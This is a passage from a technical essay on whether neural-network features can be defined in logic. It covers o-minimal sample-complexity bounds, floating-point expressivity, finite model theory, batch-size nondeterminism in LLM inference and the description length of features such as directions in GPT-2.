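The continuous theory also limits how complicated a network's features can be. In exact arithmetic, a network with one input and one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons computes a function made of at most k + 1 straight pieces. The inputs with positive output form at most one interval on each piece, so they form at most k + 1 intervals in total. With three neurons, the limit is four for any choice of real-valued weights.

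By contrast, a list can define a set that contains every other one of the 63,487 different finite values in half precision, and this set has more than 31,000 separate runs. In a 32-bit format, such a set has billions of runs. The number of runs in a listed set is limited only by the number of values in the format, whereas the limit of k + 1 depends only on the architecture.

Bounds of this kind explain why definability matters in learning theory. The main question there is how many examples are enough for the error rate on the examples to be close to the true error rate. Kratsios and colleagues prove that for a fixed definable architecture that classifies inputs into two classes, it is enough to have

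N ≥ C(K + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two error rates differ by at most ε for every setting of the weights at once. The constant C is universal. K depends on the architecture and on the formulas that define its operations, but not on the size of the weights or on the source of the examples.

The proof bounds the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the architecture can label in every possible way as its weights vary. A family of sets defined by a single formula in an o-minimal structure has finite VC dimension. Outside such structures the VC dimension can be infinite, as it is for a network with one weight w that answers "yes" when sin(wx) > 0. For example, the inputs could be 1, 2, 4 and 8, with w = 2πθ, where θ is 0.01101 in binary. The first four digits after the point are 0, 1, 1, 0, and the network answers yes, no, no, yes, with each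 0 giving "yes" and each 1 giving "no". By choosing the digits we can obtain any labels we like, and with more digits we can do the same for as many inputs as we like. A weight in an o-minimal structure can also have unlimited digits, but no definable network of fixed size can turn them all into labels in this way.

Usvyatsov (2019), in *On Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, makes the connection with the number of weights. If a network has m weights, a single formula φ(x, w) defines the set of inputs it accepts, for every setting w of the weights. By a theorem on o-minimal structures, such a family can label n inputs in at most about nᵐ ways, up to a constant, whereas there are 2ⁿ ways in all. To prove that the exponent cannot be lower in general, Usvyatsov uses the formula

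x = y₁ or x = y₂ or … or x = y_m.

This is an enumerative definition with its m entries left blank. The blanks can be filled in to pick out any set of up to m inputs. The continuous theory therefore allows lists, but a list of more than m inputs needs more parameters.

Usvyatsov uses this to derive a bound on the number of examples that is almost linear in m. But the bound contains another constant that may depend on the network, so it doesn't follow that the number of examples grows almost linearly as networks get larger.

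### Any finite class is learnable too

Learning theory has its own finiteness argument. A network with P weights of b bits each has at most 2ᵇᴾ settings, so on a computer it can represent only finitely many rules. For any finite class of H rules, a standard calculation shows that

N ≥ ln(2H/δ)/(2ε²)

examples are enough. Every architecture is then learnable on a computer, whether its activation function is ReLU or sine.

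However, the bound grows with the number of bits. For 10,000 weights, an error margin ε of 0.05 and a failure probability δ of 0.01, the formula gives about 22 million examples with 16-bit weights and about 44 million with 32-bit weights. The result is almost useless for a class that contains every possible set of states. The toy layer has 65,536 states, and the formula gives about 9 million examples for learning an arbitrary set of them.

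Usvyatsov finds the finite-bits argument "somewhat unsatisfying" as an explanation of how many examples networks need. Definability is a close parallel because finiteness again guarantees an answer for everything, while people who work with the continuous model want an answer that distinguishes between cases and doesn't depend on the number format.

But better answers don't require the continuum. Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer (2024), in *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure*, treat the inputs as a finite grid throughout and improve the bounds by using the distances between grid points. They observe that numbering the points of a finite set places them on a line, which distorts their distances. If we put the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) at 0, 2 and 1, the third point ends up too close to the other two. Representing the grid on a line gives a bound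 that shrinks quickly with more examples but starts from a very large constant. Representing it in more dimensions gives a smaller constant but slower shrinkage, so the best choice depends on the number of examples. A finite grid, like the continuum, has useful geometry that a bare list of points leaves out.

O-minimality, by contrast, distinguishes too little. Kratsios and colleagues stress that almost every standard architecture passes their test, so passing it doesn't show which architecture is better. Likewise, requiring a feature to be definable in an o-minimal structure rules out infinite oscillation, but "cat", "cat + car" and an arbitrary half-space can all meet that requirement.

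### What rounding does to a network

The discussion so far has assumed exact arithmetic, but networks run in floating point. *Expressive power of ReLU and step networks under floating-point operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example of how far the results can differ. In exact arithmetic, the expression (1/d) × ((1 + d) − 1) equals 1 for every nonzero d. In half precision with d = 1/4,096, the sum 1 + d rounds to 1, so the result is 0.

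Proofs about exact networks can fail in the same way. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, point to a small network that an earlier proof used to find the smaller of two non-negative numbers:

½(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

In half precision, when x = 1 and y = 1/4,096, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so the network returns 0 instead of 1/4,096.

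Rounding can also add abilities. An *identity activation* passes each number on unchanged, so in exact arithmetic a network with identity activations computes only functions of the form Ax + b. On a machine that rounds every result to half precision, consider the network

r(x) = x − ((x + 2,048) − 2,048).

In exact arithmetic, r(x) is always 0. On the machine, the numbers from 2,048 to 4,096 are 2 apart. If x is an even whole number below 2,048, r(x) is still 0. If x is odd, the machine rounds x + 2,048 up or down by 1, so r(x) is 1 or −1. The network therefore distinguishes odd from even for every whole number from 0 to 2,047, using only addition and subtraction. With 16,777,216 in place of 2,048, the same architecture distinguishes them in 32-bit arithmetic for every whole number below 16,777,216.

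In this example, the exact network's output is constant, but the rounded network's output alternates thousands or millions of times, depending on the precision. The continuous bounds therefore do not carry over unchanged to rounded networks.

### Floating-point networks that represent every function

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* that, under two conditions, four-layer networks can exactly represent every function from a set of floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs.

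One condition is that for any two different inputs, some first-layer neuron can give them different activations without producing numbers so large that later steps overflow. Distinguishing every pair of inputs is also necessary, because if every possible first-layer neuron gives two inputs the same activation, no later layer can separate them. The other condition, which is mild, is that the activation function must return exactly 0 somewhere and also return values of moderate size.

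The proof builds a lookup table:

1. For a chosen input z, the first layer contains neurons that between them separate z from every other input.
2. The next layer checks each of those activations against its value at z, once from above and once from below.
3. The third layer combines the checks, and gives a fixed non-zero value if all of them succeed and 0 otherwise. Only z passes every check.
4. The last layer multiplies this value by suitable weights to produce the required output for z, and adds up the results for all choices of z.

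Such a network is an enumerative definition encoded in weights. Four layers are enough, but they have to be very wide. In half precision, even a single input number between −16,384 and 16,384 can take 59,391 values, and the construction has a separate part for each.

Park and colleagues (2026) prove the result for correctly rounded ReLU, GELU, sine and identity activations on half-precision inputs in that range. For the sigmoid and tanh, it holds for all finite half-precision inputs. Real software often computes activation functions with an error of a few of the smallest representable steps from the correctly rounded value. The theorem still holds with such errors if the format has at least seven mantissa bits, although the proven range is somewhat smaller for some functions. It also holds for any fixed reduction order.

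Hwang and colleagues conclude that a program using only floating-point additions and multiplications, with suitable constants and no branches or loops, can reproduce any floating-point program that always halts on finite inputs and returns finite or infinite numbers. Over the reals, additions and multiplications yield only polynomials. In floating-point arithmetic, they can express every such function, even without "less than", "or" and "there is" in the vocabulary.

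### Where universal representation fails

Correctly rounded cosine is an exception. Park and colleagues prove that cosine networks cannot represent every function on a moderately wide range of inputs, because they cannot distinguish 0 from the smallest positive number. In half precision that number is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

Near 0 the cosine is so flat that it rounds to 1 for every argument up to about 0.022. To produce two different activations, a neuron needs a bias that shifts its arguments past this flat region. The representable numbers there are much further apart than 2⁻²⁴, so the neuron also needs a weight of more than 100 to keep the tiny difference between the inputs from being rounded away. Multiplying an input of 8,192 by such a weight overflows to infinity, whose cosine is NaN. The NaN spreads to the output, so any network that separates the two small inputs fails on the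 large one.

The same argument applies to 1 + x², the hyperbolic cosine and the bell curve e^(−x²/2), which all equal 1 and are flat at 0. It does not apply to sine, because sine is 0 at 0 and floating-point numbers are most closely spaced near 0.

| Activation function | Definable on the whole line in an o-minimal structure? | Exact networks | Correctly rounded networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Compute only functions Ax + b | Represent every function |
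| ReLU, tanh | Yes | Approximate every continuous function on a bounded region | Represent every function |
| Sine | No | Approximate every continuous function on a bounded region | Represent every function |
| Cosine | No | Approximate every continuous function on a bounded region | Cannot represent some functions |
| e^(−x²/2) | Yes | Approximate every continuous function on a bounded region | Cannot represent some functions |

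The last column refers to the input ranges just described. Its entries don't correlate with those in the o-minimality column, so whether an activation function is well behaved over the reals is a poor guide to what its rounded version can represent.

Cosine's failure does not contradict the finiteness argument, because {0} and {2⁻²⁴} can each still be defined in terms of order. It refutes only the narrower claim that, for every such set, some cosine network can compute it. The positive theorem shows that, for every set of inputs in the permitted range, some ReLU network with suitable weights responds to that set, but not that any particular trained network does.

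### Which continuous results survive

Approximation results largely still hold under rounding. Park and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that rounded ReLU and step networks can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, apart from the unavoidable error of rounding the answer. They can also memorise n input–output pairs with a number of weights proportional to n, as exact networks can. Some results become stronger, because a rounded network has only finitely many values to match and can match them all perfectly, while an exact network would have to match infinitely many and can usually only approximate its target.

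The theorem that definable operations make definable networks still holds with rounding, but in a weaker form. For numbers that don't overflow, rounding to half precision is a step function with finitely many steps, so it is definable in an o-minimal structure. We can therefore include it among the operations and apply the theorem of Kratsios and colleagues to the rounded network. But K in their bound depends on the formulas for the operations, and rounding has more steps at higher precision. The bound is still finite, but it is no longer guaranteed to be independent of the number format, which was the main advantage over enumeration.

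The exact definition of a particular feature still describes the machine well if there is enough margin between W·a and the threshold. When a machine adds up d products wᵢaᵢ, a standard bound on the rounding error is d × u × (|w₁a₁| + … + |w_d a_d|), where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. For 768 products and a 32-bit running total, d × u is about 0.00005. If W·a differs from the threshold by more than the error bound, the exact and rounded sums fall on the same side. This bound doesn't include errors from earlier layers, so a real check has to track those through the network as well. States close to the threshold may end up on the wrong side, but a feature with few such states has nearly the same extension on the machine as in the idealised network. The odd-and-even network has no margin, since its exact output is 0 for every input and the whole signal is rounding error.

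## Whether one definition must hold across precisions, machines and network sizes

The finiteness argument gives a separate formula for each network on each machine, but researchers who find a feature in a model running in 16-bit arithmetic usually expect the same description to apply when someone runs the model in 32 bits or trains a wider version. Kolaitis (2003), in *On the Expressive Power of Logics on Finite Models*, distinguishes local definability, on one fixed structure, from *uniform* definability, where a single formula must pick out the right set in every structure of a class. Kolaitis compares uniform definability to algorithms, which must give the correct answer on every input.

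A uniform definition can be impossible even for two structures. Half precision and bfloat16 each have 65,536 bit patterns, and the comparison function *totalorder* ranks each set without ties, so the two orders have the same structure. But 48,128 patterns rank below 1 in half precision, and 49,024 do in bfloat16. Any formula about order that is true of 1 in half precision is therefore also true of the bfloat16 pattern with the same rank, which is 1/128. So no single formula using only order defines 1, or the feature "this activation is above 1", in both formats. If the vocabulary includes multiplication, one formula works for both, because 1 is the only number that leaves every number unchanged when multiplied by it.

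### The alternation example

On a finite line of points, only one set P contains the first point and exactly one point from each pair of neighbours. On a line of seven points, P consists of points 1, 3, 5 and 7. For any particular line, we can write a formula that lists the members of P using only the order of the points. No single formula does this for all finite lines, and Otto (2016) sets the proof as an exercise in *Finite Model Theory*.

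The standard proof uses a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, on two structures. In each round, Spoiler picks an element of either structure, and Duplicator answers with an element of the other. Duplicator wins if, after r rounds, the chosen elements are related in the same way in both structures. The number of rounds corresponds to a sentence's depth, which is how many quantifiers ("there is" and "for every") are nested inside one another, so "there is an x such that for every y …" has depth 2. Kolaitis proves that Duplicator can always win the r-round game exactly when the same sentences of depth r are true in both structures.

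The game is simplest when the points have no relations at all, like interchangeable neurons without names. Duplicator answers a new point with a new point and a repeated point with its partner. This works for r rounds whenever both sets have at least r points. So no sentence of depth 10 distinguishes a layer of 10 active neurons from a layer of 11, and no single formula expresses "an even number of neurons are active" for layers of every width. (For each particular width, a formula can list the even numbers up to that width.)

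Spoiler can do better on a line. Suppose one line has two points, the other has three, and the game lasts two rounds. Spoiler picks the middle of the three. Whichever point Duplicator picks on the shorter line has no point on one side, so Spoiler picks a point on that side of the longer line and wins. With lines of three and four points, Duplicator survives both rounds. In general, Duplicator wins the r-round game on two lines of different lengths exactly when both have at least 2ʳ − 1 points.

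This theorem settles the alternation example:

1. Suppose that a formula φ(x) of depth r defines P on every finite line. Take a line of 2ʳ⁺¹ points, and compare point number 2ʳ with the next one.
2. To the left of these two points there are 2ʳ − 1 and 2ʳ points. To the right there are 2ʳ and 2ʳ − 1.
3. Each of these four stretches has at least 2ʳ − 1 points. Duplicator can therefore win the game between the line with the one point marked and the line with the other marked, by playing separately on the left and on the right.
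4. So φ is true of both points or of neither, but P contains exactly one of them.

The same argument works on every longer line.

### The last bit of a floating-point number

Floating-point formats contain the same pattern. Half precision has 31,744 nonnegative finite values, and in increasing order their last mantissa bits alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. The alternation continues when the exponent changes, because the mantissa then goes from all ones to all zeros. Arithmetic depends on this bit because, under the usual rule for ties, which Park and colleagues include in their definition of rounding, a result halfway between two floats rounds to the one whose last mantissa bit is 0.

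At any given precision, we can define the set of values whose last bit is 0 by listing them. But a formula of depth r that uses only the order of the values can't define this set on any line of 2ʳ⁺¹ or more points. Such a formula therefore needs a depth of at least 14 for half precision, 30 for the standard 32-bit format and 62 for the 64-bit format, which is two less than the number of bits. Because the required depth grows with the number of bits, no single formula of this kind works at every precision.

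The answer changes if the vocabulary also includes the machine's own addition and subtraction. Except among the very smallest numbers, the last bit of x is 0 exactly when

there is an h such that h + h is the gap between x and the next number up, and x + h = x.

In half precision, the gap above both 2,048 and 2,050 is 2, so h, half the gap, is 1. 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so the last bit of 2,048 is 0, while 2,050 + 1 rounds up to 2,052, so the last bit of 2,050 is 1. This test doesn't work for the smallest numbers, where half the gap is too small to represent. Doubling is exact there, so the last bit of x is 0 when x = y + y for some y. Combining the two tests, with the second restricted to those small numbers, gives one formula for every format that rounds in the usual way.

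Finite precision alone doesn't determine whether a feature has a uniform definition. The same property can have a short uniform definition in one vocabulary and none in another, and each of these facts needs its own proof.

### Beth's theorem on finite structures

The two conditions implicitly define P over the finite lines, but no explicit definition matches the implicit one. Beth's theorem therefore fails if we consider only finite structures. Stolboushkin credits Gurevich with discovering this in 1984.

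The proof of Beth's theorem requires the conditions to fix P in every structure, including infinite ones. Some infinite orders also have a first point, a last point and a neighbour on each side of every point in between. In the stretch infinitely far from both ends, the conditions allow either alternating pattern, so they don't fix P there. The same happened on the extra chain in the first section's successor example.

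Adding more conditions can't solve this problem. As Otto points out, if some set of conditions determined P on the finite lines and also had a unique solution on all infinite structures, Beth's theorem would give an explicit formula defining P on the finite lines, which is impossible.

Van Benthem, ten Cate and Yang (2026) note, however, that the theorem remains true over finite structures for modal logic, a weaker language whose formulas describe a structure from one point by following its arrows. Every modal formula that is true somewhere is true in some finite structure, so any modal inference that is valid over finite structures is valid over all structures. First-order logic lacks this property because some of its sentences are true only in infinite structures.

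### What implicit definitions can fix

A causal description of a feature usually defines it implicitly, by giving conditions on whatever plays a certain role in the network. If those conditions have exactly one solution in a single finite network, we can convert them into an explicit list. The conversion may be impossible across an infinite family of networks.

*Implicit definability on finite structures and unambiguous computations* (Kolaitis, 1990) studies how much more implicit definitions can express than explicit ones. For finite structures with an order, the answer gives a logical characterisation of a class of problems called UP ∩ coUP. UP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has exactly one certificate of a specified kind, which a computer can check in polynomial time. coUP requires the same of every "no". One problem in both classes is whether a number N has a prime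 factor below k. The list of N's prime factors in increasing order is unique, a computer can check it quickly, and it settles the question either way. In an implicit definition, the certificate is the one relation that satisfies the definition's conditions, and checking it means checking that it satisfies them.

Without an order, the results concern *fixpoint queries*, which we compute by applying a rule repeatedly until it adds nothing new. An example is whether one can get from x to y by following edges. Kolaitis shows that every fixpoint query belongs to a pair of relations that first-order conditions fix jointly, but some natural fixpoint queries are not implicitly definable by themselves. A condition may therefore have to fix a helper relation along with the one we want.

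Allowing infinitely long formulas restores enumeration on finite lines. The formula "no points lie below x, or exactly two do, or exactly four do, and so on" defines the alternating set on every finite line. Two variables are enough if they are reused, since "at least k points lie below x" means "some y below x has at least k − 1 points below it". Gurevich and Shelah show that this approach doesn't work for every family of structures if each formula can use only finitely many variables. Their class of finite rigid structures has no uniformly definable linear order under that limit, even if formulas can join infinitely many clauses. They build the class from randomly chosen triples of points, so the result shows that such families exist, but not that any natural family of neural networks is one.

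### Families with only a few members

Engineers use only a handful of number formats, which gives the defender of enumeration a good reply. Otto observes that for every finite structure A there is a sentence true only in A and its exact copies. For a family with two members, A and B, we can therefore write

(the structure is A, and φ_A(x)) or (the structure is B, and φ_B(x)).

This single formula defines the right set in both A and B unless they are copies of each other in the chosen vocabulary, as half precision and bfloat16 are when the vocabulary contains only order. The same method works for any finite family, so a definition that must hold across today's formats only has to list the formats as well as the states.

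To exclude trivial definitions, we need either an infinite family of networks or a limit on the size of the formula. Using the family of all possible precisions and widths is reasonable if we regard the number of bits as an engineering choice that could have been different. But someone who cares only about one deployed model doesn't have to use it.

### Texts of any length

An infinite family also arises without new hardware, because texts have no maximum length. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study transformers that use a fixed finite set of numbers but accept input strings of any length. In their main setting, each position attends only to earlier ones, and the transformers have no positional encodings. They prove that these transformers recognise exactly the sets of strings definable in a small logic. Its basic formulas name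 the symbol at the current position, and it combines them with "and", "not" and "at some earlier position". To express "contains an a, later a b, and later still a c", we start beyond the end of the string and write "at some earlier position there is a c, and before that a b, and before that an a".

Li and Cotterell can describe a transformer's attention with a formula because, at fixed precision, only a limited number N of attention weights can be nonzero. Attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions, which seems to require unlimited counting, but weights spread over too many positions round to zero, so the sum has a bounded number of nonzero terms.

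The same rounding is an obstacle in the other direction, when we want a transformer to detect whether some earlier position has property ψ. An attention layer that spreads its weight equally over the earlier positions with ψ works if there are at most N of them, but wrongly outputs 0 if there are more. Li and Cotterell add a second attention layer that attends to positions which have ψ and at which the first layer detected an earlier ψ. There are at most N such positions, because the first layer fails after that. The second layer works when the first fails, so joining their outputs by "or" gives the right result.

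Li and Cotterell also describe the recognisable sets in terms of automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time. The automaton for such a set never returns to a state after leaving it. An automaton that tracks whether it has read an odd or an even number of symbols must keep returning to earlier states, so no transformer of this kind can correctly identify texts with an even number of tokens at every length. In experiments, transformers trained on sets in the predicted class generalised to longer strings with 100% accuracy. Those trained on sets outside the class made errors at every learning rate and random seed tested.

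Every state can be listed, but this result limits which properties of texts such lists can define. Later layers can check whether the state at the last position is on a given list and output yes or no, so any list of states defines a property of texts that a single formula in this small logic expresses for all lengths. No list of states in any such transformer corresponds to "an even number of tokens".

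The boundary applies only when one definition must cover texts of every length. Every finite set of strings is definable in the logic, so for any maximum length, some transformer, perhaps an enormous one, recognises the texts up to that length that have an even number of tokens.

### Addition in a different order

So far we have assumed that a given network on a given machine has one table of states and outputs. But the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition, as with 2,048 + 1 + 1 in the first section. Suppose a half-precision neuron adds the products 1, 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻¹¹, and a feature is present when the sum exceeds 1. If the machine starts with the 1, the total rounds back to 1 after each addition, and the feature is absent. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1 + 2⁻¹⁰, and the feature is present. A 32-bit running total gives the right answer in either order here,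 but has the same problem with 2⁻²⁴ in place of 2⁻¹¹.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order varies in practice. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, using small programs called *kernels* to carry out individual operations on the chip. How a kernel does this depends on the size of the batch. Each processor core can add up a whole row of products by itself when the batch is large. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each row between several cores and then combine their partial sums. In the example above, this split could put the 1 in one part and the two small numbers in the other.

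Thinking Machines Lab identified varying batch size as the main source of nondeterminism in language models, rather than cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which many people had blamed. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave the same bits every time, but multiplying one row alone instead of as part of a batch of 2,048 changed the result. The largest difference was about 1,669, in sums whose terms had a total magnitude of around two billion. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see, so the same prompt can give different results for no visible reason. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism.

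### How much the outputs change

A language model generates text one token at a time, so a tiny rounding difference that changes one token can change all the text after it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a standard server ran one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different completions. With kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

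Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, so exact arithmetic would have given the same answers in every configuration. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviations across the 12 configurations were:

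| Test and measure | bfloat16 | Half precision | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, accuracy (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME'24, answer length (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| MATH500, accuracy (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH500, answer length (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |

Both tests consist of mathematics problems. Models that don't write out long chains of reasoning varied less.

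The changes happen when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. More mantissa bits make such reversals rarer, but the MATH500 results show that even 32-bit arithmetic doesn't eliminate them.

### Which features this affects

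The order in which the machine adds numbers doesn't affect a feature defined as a set of activation states, because the list of states stays the same. But it can change which state an input produces and which output follows from a state. A feature defined as a set of inputs, or by its causal effects, can therefore have a different extension at each batch size.

A defender of enumeration can add the batch size, kernel and hardware to each row of the table, as we did with the random bits of stochastic rounding. The table is still finite, because there are finitely many combinations. But each row now describes a text together with the conditions on a server. *French* is supposed to be a property of the text, so it shouldn't depend on how many people are using the server. Its definition would then need a rule for combining the configurations, such as counting only the texts that have the feature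 in all of them.

Server conditions affect a model's token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of how these probabilities vary between runs, suggests that an attacker might use the variation to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load.

A list of the states that French texts produced in one configuration is especially fragile. If one number in a 768-number layer changes in its last bit, the new state may not be on the list, even though the network processes it in almost the same way. The condition W·a > t still applies to the new state and gives the same answer as before if W·a was far enough from the threshold. The rounding bound from the previous section holds for every reduction order. A list could include all the nearby states too, but deciding which ones count would require a rule such as W·a > t.

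### Fixing one implementation

The simplest reply is to choose one implementation and declare that its table is the network's table. Engineers can do this by making every kernel *batch-invariant*, so that it adds up each row in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and the SGLang team later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication could be up to 36.2 times slower than the standard kernel. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for a whole model with minimal overhead, including a pair designed for different batch conditions that add in the same order. The slowdown therefore seems to depend heavily on how much engineering goes into the kernels.

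There are cheaper ways to get a single table:

- *CoRun* keeps most of the standard kernels and pads batches to a fixed shape, since most of those kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of that shape.
- *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch, but doesn't guarantee the same result at a different batch size.
- *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly with ordinary kernels, checks it against a reproducible computation, and goes back when the two disagree. The extra cost is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need reproducible answers.

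*Vosti* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that a request gets the same result however the server batches it, splits it into chunks or reuses stored computations.

These methods give a deployed model a single table, which resolves the objection that it has none. But the choice of table is arbitrary, because a different fixed order would be just as deterministic and could put a borderline text on the other side of a threshold. The table also lasts only as long as the system. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics processor or software version may return different values, even when each is deterministic by itself. After such a change, anyone who had defined *French* by listing the states it produced would have to compile the list again.

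## How long a definition has to be

The most obvious objection to an enumerative definition is its length. Someone can accept the finiteness argument, that every feature of a finite network has some definition, and still say that what matters is whether the feature has a short one. The *description length* of a set is the number of bits needed to define it in a fixed language. Two sets of states in the same network on the same machine can have different description lengths, so we can compare features by length without imagining an infinite family of networks.

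### Most sets have no short definition

Suppose a layer has N possible states. To specify any set of them, we can go through the states in a fixed order and write 1 for each state in the set and 0 for each state outside it. This table takes N bits. For most sets, no language does noticeably better:

1. A definition is a string of bits, and each string defines at most one set.
2. The number of strings with fewer than N − k bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ − 1.
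3. There are 2ᴺ sets of states. So the fraction of them with a definition more than k bits shorter than the table is below 2⁻ᵏ.

The toy layer of two 8-bit neurons has 65,536 states. Fewer than one in a million sets of these states can be defined in under 65,516 bits, which is 20 less than the number of states. This is true whether the definition is written in first-order logic, English or a programming language.

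Simple rules define some of the rare exceptions. In the toy layer, 31,878 pairs of finite values satisfy x + y > 0. Listing them takes about 510,000 bits at 16 bits per state, and the table takes 65,536 bits. The inequality takes 40 bits at 8 bits per character, if we agree that it applies only to finite values.

Small sets are also exceptions. The six states with x + y > 400 take 96 bits to list, not much more than the 56 bits needed to write the inequality. Six states chosen at random also take 96 bits to list. A limit on length therefore excludes long lists but still allows short, arbitrary ones.

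We can't use the counting bound to identify which sets have short definitions. If definitions are written in a general programming language, no program can compute the length of the shortest definition for every finite set. If one could, a short program could use it to search through the finite sets in order and print the first one whose shortest definition exceeds a billion bits. That short program would itself define the set in far fewer bits, which is a contradiction.

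### The sizes for GPT-2

The smallest GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. At each token position it keeps a running list of 768 numbers, the *residual vector*, which every layer reads and updates. It has about 124 million weights. If all the numbers have 16 bits, the sizes are:

| What we write down | Bits |
|---|---|
| One state of one residual vector | 12,288 |
| A direction and a threshold | 12,304 |
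| One full-length input | About 16,000 |
| All the weights | About 2 billion |
| A table with one bit for each state of one residual vector | About 10³⁶⁹⁹ |
| A table with one bit for each full-length input | About 10⁴⁸¹⁴ |

Nobody could write down either table, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A list of states that took as many bits as the model's weights would have about 160,000 entries, roughly the number of tokens in a novel. A direction with a threshold takes only 16 bits more than a single entry in that list, and it classifies all 10³⁶⁹⁹ states.

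### The network as its own definition

Suppose a feature of GPT-2's inputs is present when W·a > t, where a is the residual vector at a certain layer and position, W is a direction and t is a threshold. One definition of the feature is "Run the network on the input, read off a, and check whether W·a > t." Written in full, this definition contains the weights, the direction, the threshold and instructions for the arithmetic, including the reduction order. The weights account for nearly all of its length, about 2 billion bits. The definition is explicit, and it is shorter than the table of inputs by a factor of more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁴.

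We can also write such a definition in logic. Ahvonen and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number format and fixed limits on the complexity of the activation functions, the size of the logical program for a network grows only in proportion to the number of neurons plus the number of connections. They also prove that a program of size s can be converted into a network with a number of neurons proportional to s, so a feature with a short program of this kind can be computed by a small network. They remark that if size doesn't matter, a single true-or-false function trivially suffices for any network with finitely many inputs and one output. This is the finiteness argument, which they avoid by keeping track of size.

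These programs are short partly because they can name an intermediate result and reuse it. Take a network with 768 inputs and 12 fully connected layers of 768 neurons. If we write one neuron in the last layer as a formula in terms of the layer before, and keep substituting back to the inputs, the final formula mentions inputs about 4 × 10³⁴ times. A cleverer formula might avoid this growth. According to *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter, 2025), it is an open conjecture that for some formulas, writing out every repetition causes growth faster than any polynomial, even after the best possible rewriting.

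However, "run the network and read off the value" explains hardly more than the table does. Someone who asks what a direction in GPT-2 represents already has the network and the direction, so the definition gives them no new information.

Suppose we accept only definitions of up to 3 billion bits. By the counting bound, this excludes almost every set of inputs. But it allows every feature that can be specified by a direction in GPT-2, because a definition can include running the network and still fit within the limit. If *cat* and *car* are directions, their sum, "cat + car", is also a direction, and its definition is the same length as theirs. The limit therefore can't distinguish real features from mixtures, as Elhage and colleagues wanted to do.

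A much lower limit, such as a million bits, is more demanding. "The text contains the word *the*" easily meets it. If a simple rule matches a feature except on a few inputs, we can add a list of exceptions, and a million bits leaves room for about 60 full-length ones. Finding such a definition for a feature of GPT-2 would be a real discovery, because it would replace billions of bits of weights with something a person could read. (Even then it might explain little, for instance if the rule matched the feature only by coincidence.)

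### From a proof of uniqueness to a formula

When researchers have only an implicit definition of a feature, Beth's theorem doesn't determine how long the matching explicit definition is. If they also have a proof that the conditions leave only one candidate, they can turn it into an explicit formula with an algorithm described in *On the Completeness of Interpolation Algorithms* (2024). In databases, the implicit definition corresponds to a specification and the explicit one to an implementation, according to *Beth-like definability results, proof-theoretically* (Pradic, Benedikt and Wernhard, 2024).

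An example from Koopmann and colleagues shows how this works. Let q, r and s mean that three neurons are on, and let p mean that a feature is present. The conditions are:

- if p, then q and r;
- if q and s, then p;
- if r, then s.

We want to define p using only q and r. As in the proof of Beth's theorem, we write the conditions out a second time, with p′ and s′ in place of p and s. To prove that q and r determine p, we assume that p is true and p′ is false, and look for a contradiction in every case:

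1. Since p is true, the first copy makes q and r true.
2. Since p′ is false, the second copy doesn't allow q and s′ to be true together. So q is false or s′ is false.
3. If q is false, this contradicts step 1.
4. If s′ is false, the second copy makes r false, which also contradicts step 1.

The two copies differ on q in one case and on r in the other. Joining these two facts with "and" gives the explicit definition "q and r".

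ten Cate and Comer give the general rules. If the first copy asserts a fact and the second denies it, that case contributes the fact. If the first copy denies it and the second asserts it, the case contributes its negation. A contradiction inside the first copy contributes "false", and one inside the second contributes "true". Where the proof splits into cases, we join the contributions by "or" if the split came from the first copy, and by "and" if it came from the second, as in step 2. In first-order logic, we also put back a "for every" or "there is" when a contribution mentions an object that only one copy has introduced.

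Koopmann and colleagues show that the length of the definition is at most proportional to the size of the proof, because each case contributes one piece.

Different proofs can lead to different definitions. In another of their examples, the conditions force p, q and r to be all true or all false. Then "q", "r", "q and r" and "q or r" are all correct definitions of p, and the first two are equally short. Similarly, the first and third hidden neurons in the adding network both hold a + b. The network uses only the first, but both give equally short definitions of the sum, so we can't choose between them by length.

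### Proofs that use lemmas

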